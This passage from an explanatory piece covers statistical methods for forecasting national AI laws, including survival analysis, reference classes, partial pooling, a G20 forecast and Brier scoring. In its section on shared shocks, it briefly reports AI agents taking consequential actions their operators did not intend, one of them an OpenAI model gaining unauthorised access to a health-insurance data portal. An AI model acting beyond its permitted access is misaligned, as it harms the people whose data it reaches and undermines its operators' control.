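| Two years | 7 | 1 (South Korea), or 14% |
| Three years | 5 | 0 |
| Four years | 2 | 1 (EU), or 50% |

These rates treat Kazakhstan's bill as introduced in 2025. Although a longer deadline can't make a bill less likely to pass, the rate falls from 14% to zero because South Korea's bill is too recent to count in the three-year row and the EU missed the three-year mark by about a month.

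*Survival analysis*, which medical researchers developed to account for patients still alive when a trial ended, makes better use of the data. A pending bill counts up to the last date it was observed, then drops out of the calculation without counting as a success or a failure. Here is an example with 20 invented bills.

| Year since introduction | Pending at the start | Pass | Lapse | Still pending, not observed any longer |
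|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Second | 10 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Third | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

In the first year, 2/20 or 10% of the bills pass, and 16/20 or 80% are still pending at the end. In the second year, 2 of the 10 bills under observation pass, so the estimated share of all bills that pass in that year is 0.80 × 2/10, or 16%. Since 7 of those 10 are still pending afterwards, the share pending falls to 0.80 × 7/10, or 56%. In the third year, 0.56 × 2/4, or 28%, pass. The estimated chance of passing is therefore

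- 10% within one year,
- 26% within two years,
- 54% within three years.

Dividing the six successes by all 20 bills would have given 30%, and dividing by the nine finished bills would have given 67%. Neither figure is tied to a deadline, so neither estimates how likely a bill is to pass by a particular date.

The method assumes that recent bills are as likely to pass as older ones were at the same age. That could easily be wrong for AI. Governments that introduced bills in 2025 had seen the EU postpone or renegotiate its own rules, and some may have introduced a bill mainly to appear active. The third-year figure also depends on only four bills. If one of the two that passed that year had stayed pending, the three-year estimate would be 40%.

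### The reference-class problem

Suppose someone wants to know how likely Brazil's bill is to become law. A *reference class* is a set of past events similar enough to inform the forecast, and the *base rate* is how often the outcome occurred in that set. Brazil's bill belongs to many reference classes, including AI bills, bills before a divided legislature, bills that have passed one house, and bills that technology companies have a reason to fight. Each class can have a different base rate, and no rule of statistics determines which class is the right one to use.

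| Reference class | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal AI proposals that have finished | 4 of 6 | 67% |
| The same, without Vietnam and Kazakhstan | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| Finished proposals that clearly came from a government or the Commission | 2 of 3 | 67% |
| US and EU bills on watermarking AI content | 7 of 43 | 16% |
| Jurisdictions with a data-protection law | 179 of 240 | 75% |

There is a good argument for dropping Vietnam and Kazakhstan when forecasting Brazil, because their parliaments rarely obstruct the leadership. That leaves two successes, the EU and South Korea, and two failures, Canada and the United Kingdom. Four cases are too few for a stable rate, since one more failure would cut it from 50% to 40%.

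Government sponsorship ought to help a bill, since governments usually control the legislative timetable. Of three government proposals, the EU's and Vietnam's passed and Canada's lapsed. South Korea's and Kazakhstan's laws are harder to classify, but if both count as government bills, four of five passed. It is also unclear how to count Brazil's and Chile's bills, because Brazil's government sent Congress a complementary AI bill in December 2025 and Chile's text merges a government proposal with a parliamentary one (CADE's *Chile's Artificial Intelligence Regulation Bill Advances to the Senate*).

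The watermarking figure comes from *AI Watermarking* (2026), which analysed 43 legislative documents. Seven became law, six of them in American states and one, the AI Act, in the EU. Most of the rejected bills failed because the legislative period ended. This class has far more cases than the list of horizontal proposals, but most are bills from American states, where introducing one is easy. It is probably a better guide to the chances of a new bill by a single Argentine senator than to those of a bill that Brazil's Senate has passed unanimously.

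Data protection seems like the closest precedent for AI law, and its rate is the highest. But 75% is the share of *jurisdictions* that have a law, after about 50 years in which they could try as often as they liked. It isn't the share of *bills* that passed. Spread evenly, it means that a jurisdiction without a law had a chance of about 2.7% of passing one in any given year:

1 − 0.25^(1/50) ≈ 0.027

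Over five years, that is about 13%. So the same history supports a 75% chance that this country will ever have a law and a 13% chance that it will pass one in the next five years. Even the 13% is crude, because countries adopted these laws slowly at first and much faster later. Calculating a pass rate for data-protection bills would require a list of the ones that failed, including the privacy reform that lapsed with Canada's AI rules in January 2025. That event would count as a failure in both classes, so the two rates wouldn't be fully independent.

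The outcome counted in past cases also has to match the outcome being forecast. Chile passed a new data-protection law that was due to take effect on 1 December 2026, but in September its government asked the Senate to delay it by a year (Carey's *Government submits bill postponing by one year the entry into force*, 2026). A forecast that an AI law will be *in force* by some date needs a base rate for entry into force, which will be lower than the rate for enactment.

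The main danger is picking the reference class after seeing the rates. Someone who expects Brazil to act can then cite 67%, and someone who doesn't can cite 16%, both from real counts. It is more honest to choose two or three classes in advance and publish the rate for each. If the rates differ as much as they do here, the gap is a fair measure of how little we can infer from the record.

### Partial pooling

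A narrow reference class fits the case well but has few members, and broadening it adds members that fit badly. *Partial pooling* combines the narrow and broad classes, giving the narrow one more weight as it grows.

In an invented example, six governments in one region have finished with an AI bill, and four of them passed it. The regional rate is 67%. Elsewhere, about 25% of comparable bills passed. The researcher decides that this wider experience should count as much as eight regional cases, which is the same as adding eight imaginary bills of which two passed:

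(2 + 4) / (8 + 6) = 6/14 ≈ 43%

The result is between the two rates, somewhat closer to 25% because eight is more than six. It is still very uncertain. The standard Bayesian version of this calculation gives a 90% chance that the true regional rate is between about 22% and 65%.

The number eight is a judgement, and it matters a lot.

| Weight of the wider experience | Estimate with 4 of 6 | Estimate with 40 of 60 |
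|---|---|---|
| 0 cases | 67% | 67% |
| 2 cases | 56% | 65% |
| 8 cases | 43% | 62% |
| 24 cases | 33% | 55% |

With 60 regional cases, the choice between zero and eight makes little difference. With six, it moves the estimate by 24 points.

The weight should depend on how much pass rates differ between regions. Counting the wider experience as eight cases at 25% is equivalent to assuming that regional rates vary around 25% with a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. If regions are more alike than that, the wider experience deserves more weight, and if they differ more, it deserves less. A researcher with data from 20 regions can estimate this variation. With two or three regions, the researcher has to assume it, and should show the result for several weights. (Laplace's rule is a special case, with a weight of two cases at 50%.)

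Pooling misleads when the group really is different from the rest. Suppose governments get 90% of their own bills passed, while bills from individual members pass 10% of the time. A pool with equal numbers of each has a rate of 50%, which is far from the rate for either kind. Pulling the estimate for a small group of government bills towards 50% would make it worse, whatever weight the researcher chose. Separating the two kinds of bill first and then pooling within each avoids this problem.

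It also misleads when the wider rate measures something else, as the 75% rate for data-protection laws does. The wider rate and the smaller group also should not include the same cases. A researcher who combines a worldwide rate that includes South Korea with an East Asian group that also includes it has counted one law twice. This mistake is easy to make because there are only four horizontal AI laws in the world.

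## Building a forecast of global AI governance

To turn a base rate into a forecast, a researcher must define the outcome precisely, adjust for each country's circumstances and allow for events that affect many countries at once. The example below asks how many G20 countries will have a horizontal AI law with binding duties in force on 31 December 2028. The G20 has 19 member countries, plus the EU and the African Union. The example's probabilities are illustrative judgements, which readers can replace with their own.

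### Fixing the resolution rule

A resolution rule states in advance which events would settle a forecast. In this example, a country counts if four things are true on the date:

- A statute, either national or from the EU, sets duties specifically for AI.
- The duties bind private companies in at least three unrelated industries, and not only the developers of the most advanced models.
- At least one of these duties already applies, and a regulator or court can penalise a company for breaking it.
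- No government or court has suspended all of them.

Four countries qualify today. France, Germany and Italy qualify through the EU's AI Act, whose transparency rules took effect in August 2026 (Buza and Vaithyanathan, 2026, *Global Digital Policy Roundup*). South Korea qualifies because its law allows fines, even though the ministry is deferring most of them. Small changes to the qualifying rule give quite different counts.

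| Rule | Count today |
|---|---|
| As written | 4 |
| Count each law once, however many countries it covers | 2 |
| Drop the requirement for a penalty | 5 (adds Japan) |
| Accept binding regulations as well as statutes | 5 (adds China) |
| Require duties for high-risk AI to apply already | 1 (only South Korea) |

Laws that don't exist yet are the hardest to classify. On 10 November 2026, Australia's prime minister announced a regulator and binding standards for all "frontier" AI companies (those with the most advanced models) operating there. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), the companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models and quickly report incidents to the government. Businesses in every industry use these models, but the duties would fall only on the developers, so the law wouldn't count under the second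 condition. Someone could reasonably decide otherwise, so the results below include both versions.

A forecaster who watches only Brazil's main AI bill could miss a separate bill on consumers' rights, which a committee of the lower house has approved, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). The bill would require transparency, human review of automated decisions and audits for discrimination. It would count towards the forecast because it would bind any company that uses AI on consumers.

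### A near miss in June 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with unusually good forecasting records). Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked when the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the institute reports that the median expert gave a 25% chance of this happening by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034.

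On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count because the question was about initial releases, and Anthropic had already released both models.

If the 25% is spread evenly over the period to the end of 2028, the risk is about 1% a month. An event that almost qualified happened within two days, which suggests that the experts may have put the risk too low, though one near miss is weak evidence. The event also partly supports the forecasters who had expected a long wait. They had argued that governments usually regulate the use of a product after its release, and the American order came after the release.

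The institute said it would monitor the next candidate, OpenAI's GPT-5.6. OpenAI limited that model's initial release at the government's request, but the company could in principle have refused. In the EU, the Commission was still only putting questions to companies in late November, according to Uuk. The British government couldn't easily have resolved the question either. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment among ten gaps in the country's framework. So the question was probably still open in early December 2026, with GPT-5.6 as the one arguable case.

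If the institute had asked whether a government would order a company to withdraw *any* model, the answer would have been yes on 12 June. If it had asked whether a government would get a company to limit a release by any means, the GPT-5.6 case would have made the answer yes. Someone who cites the 50% as the chance that "governments will step in" is treating these two questions and the one the institute asked as the same question. It would be safer to ask all three and publish the answers together.

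### From the base rate to particular countries

For this forecast, the G20 has 17 separate law-makers: the EU, which legislates for France, Germany and Italy, and the 16 other countries. Two of the 17 have enacted a horizontal AI law since January 2021. Adding up the time that each law-maker spent without one gives about 96 years, so the rate is

2 / 96 ≈ 2.1% a year

Both laws passed in 2024. Counting from January of that year leaves only 45 years without a law and raises the rate to 4.4%. The later start is more relevant to current politics, but it falls just before both laws passed, which makes the rate look high.

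A law probably has to pass by about the middle of 2028 for its duties to start by the deadline. That leaves 18 months. At the two rates, each country has about a 3% or 6% chance of passing a law in that time. Using 4% as a starting figure for each of the 15 countries without a law gives an expected total of 0.6 new laws.

Brazil is the clearest exception, because its Senate has already passed a bill. But the lower house keeps putting off its vote. In June the house's president said the text was still being drafted and depended on talks with the Senate (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). In July the house postponed the vote until after the October elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026). On 1 October the bill was still in the lower house, with 37 other proposals attached to it (Senado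 Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026).

Estimating each remaining step separately helps with a bill this far along. Australia's planned law is included for comparison, although it counts only under the looser rule.

| Step | Brazil | Australia (frontier companies only) |
|---|---|---|
| Someone introduces a bill | Done | 95% |
| It passes before the deadline | 50% | 80% |
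| At least one duty starts by the deadline | 70% | 70% |
| Nobody suspends all the duties first | 90% | 90% |
| **All of these** | **32%** | **48%** |

Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened, which matters because the steps are related. For example, a Brazilian government that had just won a hard fight over the law would be less likely than the average government to suspend it. Multiplying the chances for an average government would therefore give too low an answer.

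The 50% has the weakest support of any number in the table. The reference classes in the previous section gave pass rates between 16% and 67%, and Brazil's bill won a unanimous Senate vote but has missed a series of dates in the other house. The 70% has slightly better support, since all four existing horizontal laws had some duties in force within about 13 months of passing. The risk is that Brazil's Congress passes the bill too late in 2028.

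ACS's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* reports that legislation for an earlier Australian plan on national AI standards should reach parliament in early 2027. A forecaster could easily apply that date to the separate plan for frontier companies and be too sure of its timetable.

The other 14 countries stay close to 4% on average, after adjustments in both directions. Governments usually begin with a strategy or an ethics policy and legislate later, as Jones observes, so a country with no bill today has little time left to pass one. The British government has no timetable for a national AI bill, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham first wants G20 members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at their November 2027 summit, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A bill introduced after the summit would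 have 13 months to pass and take effect.

China could move much faster if its leaders wanted a law. However, Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) lists the laws that its legislature adopted at the November session, and none is a horizontal AI law. (The session did ratify an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization.)

The EU's example could raise the figure for other countries, but few governments have followed it so far, so this forecast includes no increase for the Brussels Effect.

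### Allowing for shared shocks

Treating the countries as independent would understate the chance of a very high or very low count, because one event can influence many governments. The summer of 2026 provided an example. *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament by the British AI minister, Narayan (2026), described several cases in which AI agents took consequential actions that their operators hadn't intended. OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute had reported incidents. In one, an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Australia's public health insurance system. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* presents the Australian plan as the government's response.

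By the end of November, a British parliamentary committee had called for legislation, the Commission was questioning two of the companies, and Burnham had asked other nations to agree that humans must keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026)). Another of his reasons was a letter from the AI Security Institute, which he quotes, warning that companies are now using AI to build their next models (transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026)).

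Most of these responses concern frontier developers, so a similar shock in 2027 would probably help laws like Australia's more than laws like Brazil's.

Forecasters can include shared shocks simply by making separate estimates for a few broad situations. In a *shared push*, an event such as a serious accident or a successful Manchester Compact leads many governments to legislate. In a *shared retreat*, governments loosen their AI rules together, perhaps to compete for investment or to avoid a trade dispute.

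| | Ordinary politics | Shared push | Shared retreat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of this situation | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Brazil qualifies | 30% | 55% | 15% |
| Each of the other 14 qualifies | 3% | 12% | 1% |
| The EU's duties survive | Treated as certain | Treated as certain | 95% |
| South Korea's duties survive | Treated as certain | Treated as certain | 90% |

Averaged over the three situations, Brazil's chance is still 32% and each other country's is still about 4%, but the countries' outcomes are now positively correlated.

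The forecast assigns only 20% to the push, partly because an agreement would be hard to reach. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the United Kingdom needs the support of the United States and China. Even a signed compact might not lead to national laws by the end of 2028.

### The distribution

Within each situation, the forecast treats the countries as independent and works out the chance of every possible count. It then averages the three sets of results, giving more weight to the more likely situations.

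| Countries on 31 December 2028 | Forecast | Same averages, no shared shocks | Forecast if frontier-only laws count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 4 | 42% | 36% | 25% |
| 5 | 32% | 40% | 35% |
| 6 | 14% | 18% | 22% |
| 7 | 6% | 4% | 10% |
| 8 or more | 3% | 1% | 6% |

(Some columns don't add up to 100% because of rounding. The last column changes only Australia's chance, to 48%. Britain's would rise a little too.)

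The single most likely result is that the number of countries stays at four, but there is a 56% chance that it rises. Shared shocks raise the chance of eight or more countries from 0.8% to 3.4% without changing the average. Counting frontier-only laws affects the middle of the distribution more than the shocks do, cutting the chance of staying at four from 42% to 25%.

Publishing the forecast as a single number would hide these differences. The first two columns both average 4.9, which is also not a possible count, since counts are whole numbers.

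Publishing the observations that would change the forecast lets readers update it without starting again.

| If this happens by the end of 2027 | Chance of five or more countries |
|---|---|
| Nothing informative | 56% |
| Brazil enacts its bill, with duties starting in 2028 | 92% |
| Brazil's lower house shelves the bill | 43% |
| Three more G20 governments introduce horizontal bills after a serious AI accident | 70% |
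| The EU postpones its high-risk duties again | 45% |

The Brazilian rows change only Brazil's own chance, to 90% or 5%. The last two rows change only the weights on the three situations. The accident raises the weight on the shared push to 50%, and another postponement raises the weight on the shared retreat to 40%. A year without news should really lower the 56% slightly, because governments would have less time left.

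A single forecaster's distribution also leaves out disagreement between forecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. If the same were true of AI law, a distribution covering both would have to be about 1.4 times as wide as one expert's (√2 ≈ 1.4). The best remedy is to ask several people to fill in the same tables and to publish all their answers.

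### How the Brier score works

The usual way to score a probability is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, where an event counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

A forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions, and lower is better. If Brazil's law is in force by the deadline, the 32% forecast scores (0.32 − 1)² = 0.46. If it isn't, the score is 0.32² = 0.10. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

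The score rewards honesty. If the true chance is 32%, saying so gives an expected score of

0.32 × 0.46 + 0.68 × 0.10 ≈ 0.22

Saying 50% instead gives 0.25, and saying 10% gives 0.27, so a forecaster gains nothing by exaggerating in either direction.

The Brier score is much worse at distinguishing between forecasters when events are rare. Suppose one forecaster gives each of the 14 long-shot countries a 4% chance of passing a law and another gives each of them zero. If one country passes a law, the first forecaster's average score is 0.067 and the second's is 0.071, although the second had called the event impossible. If no country does, the second forecaster scores better.

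To evaluate a forecast of a count, a researcher can score each threshold ("at most four", "at most five" and so on) and add up the results. The obvious baseline for the G20 forecast is a rule that always predicts no change.

| Actual count | Score of the forecast | Score of "certain to stay at four" |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | About 0.4 | 0 |
| 5 | About 0.3 | 1 |
| 6 | About 0.8 | 2 |

The no-change rule also beats this forecast if the count falls below four, so it would do better about 44% of the time even if every number in the forecast were right. One result therefore can't show whether the method works. Scoring all 15 countries separately would help less than it seems to, because a single shock could determine the outcome in several of them.

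### The record so far

The best recent evidence on long-range forecasts about AI comes from a 2022 tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast threats to humanity. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress.

| AI result | Chance given by experts | Chance given by superforecasters |
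|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21% | 9% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge across many subjects) | 25% | 7% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 44% | 20% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 9% | 2% |

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen, the same problem as with the 14 long-shot countries.

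Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they didn't beat the trend.

The resolved questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, climate technology and AI capabilities, so they do not directly test forecasts about AI law. Nobody seems to have published a large set of scored forecasts on AI legislation. The results could mislead in either direction. Laws change less often than benchmark scores, which favours the no-change rule, but a government may act suddenly after an advance in AI that forecasters also failed to expect.

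Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI risk, reports that forecasts about AI on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, have a Brier score of 0.207 on yes/no questions. This is about as good as always giving the more likely answer a 71% chance and being right 71% of the time. Analysts disagree about whether that beats chance "narrowly", and the questions weren't specifically about law.

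### What expert surveys measure

Asking experts directly is quicker than building a model, but their answers often aren't probabilities. The Council on Foreign Relations asked 350 foreign policy experts about the world in 2035. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that more than 80% expected AI governance to be fragmented, and only 5% thought domestic institutions would keep up with AI.

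The 80% is a share of experts. Suppose that 80% of them each thought fragmentation was 60% likely, and the rest thought it was 40% likely. The average probability would be only

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56%

More than 70% of the experts also named a serious AI accident as the most likely trigger for change. This result is a reason to include accidents in the shared push, but it doesn't measure how likely an accident is, or how likely governments are to pass a law after one. The experts may also have chosen accidents because people tend to remember crises that led to laws.

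In a *Delphi study*, researchers question experts anonymously in several rounds. In the traditional version, experts see a summary of the group's answers after each round and can revise their own, which is meant to bring them closer to agreement. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, used a Policy Delphi, a version designed to map disagreements instead. They invited 203 specialists in European AI policy, of whom 29 answered over two rounds in mid-2024.

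Many of the questions asked how likely and how desirable a development was, each on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Statement | Likely or very likely | Desirable or very desirable |
|---|---|---|
| Strong global AI governance exists by the end of the decade | 28% | 86% |
| Governments severely restrict larger AI models for safety reasons within a few years | 9% | 48% |
| The AI Act's risk-based approach proves future-proof | 34% | Most leaned towards desirable |

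Ojanen and colleagues use the term "desirability-probability gap" for the difference between how desirable experts find an outcome and how probable they think it is. A survey that asked about only one of these could easily confuse what experts want with what they expect. The panel was split on whether other jurisdictions would adopt the EU's rules, and most panelists thought that keeping those rules up to date depended more on enforcement resources than on the rules' definitions.

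The Policy Delphi has limits as a forecast. Twenty-two people answered the first round, so 9% is two people. Only two came from industry, and the panel ranked the risk of regulation harming innovation last among the key issues. Ojanen and colleagues let new experts join in the second round and didn't show them the first round's full results, so we can't tell from the study whether people changed their minds after seeing other answers. Nobody can calculate a Brier score for "likely" unless the expert says what probability it stands for.

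### The case for scenarios

Convergence Analysis argues that for some questions about AI, even a careful probability has little evidence behind it. Forecasters normally start from a reference class of similar past events, but there is no record of how often societies have survived the arrival of transformative AI. Convergence Analysis recommends supplementing forecasts with *scenario planning*, which tests a strategy against several plausible futures without first deciding which is most likely.

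The planner begins by choosing a few important uncertainties and combining their possible values. For example, three dates for the arrival of human-level AI and three levels of difficulty in making it safe give nine scenarios. Studying the combinations can show effects that studying each uncertainty separately would miss. For instance, whether early arrival is welcome or disastrous might depend on how hard it is to make the AI safe.

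The number of scenarios grows very quickly as uncertainties are added. Hua and Belfield's study of EU competition law had 486 possible combinations, so they examined the uncertainties one at a time. Kilian and colleagues had 14 uncertainties with 47 possible values between them, which gave 15,116,544 combinations. They used software and a survey of experts to reduce these to four scenarios. Convergence Analysis notes that the accuracy of those four is limited by how well the experts can predict events.

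This way of planning works well when one choice is good in every scenario. Customers and courts could ask a company selling hiring software in Brazil for records of its system's decisions whether or not the AI bill passes, so the company might keep them without relying on the 32% figure.

Other choices depend on the probability. Suppose preparing for the Brazilian law now would cost a company €2 million, and would save it €5 million if the law's duties are in force by the end of 2028. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance of that is above 2/5, or 40%. At 32% the company should wait, but a reasonable person could put the chance at 45% and reach the opposite decision. A company that saw "32%" without the reasons for it might not realise how close the choice was. This seems the strongest practical argument against publishing a precise number.

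The main objection to scenarios is that nobody can score them. If a planner describes four futures and one of them roughly happens, that isn't evidence of skill, because the planner never said which was more likely. A vague enough set of scenarios would cover almost anything. Planners also still need probabilities when a strategy works in some futures and fails in others. Convergence Analysis accepts that they then have to decide which futures are more likely.

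Forecasters can also make estimates when no close reference class exists. For Anderson-Samways and Delaney's *The US Government’s Role in Advanced AI Development*, six professional forecasters and five policy experts considered whether the US government would lead the development of advanced AI. They first saw data on whether the government or private companies had developed earlier technologies, including the computer and the atomic bomb, then discussed the question and made their estimates. The result was a 34% chance that a government-led project will build and acquire the first AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold.

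The atomic bomb is a distant analogy, and the 34% estimate could be badly wrong. But anyone can see which analogies went into it, argue for different ones, and eventually check it against what happens. It's reasonable to trust this estimate much less than one based on hundreds of similar cases and still prefer it to an unstated guess.

Scenarios and forecasts are also more compatible than the debate over them suggests. In the G20 example, the shared push and shared retreat are scenarios with probabilities. To make them scorable, a forecaster could, for example, define the push as at least three more G20 governments introducing horizontal AI bills by the end of 2027, and publish the 20% probability now.
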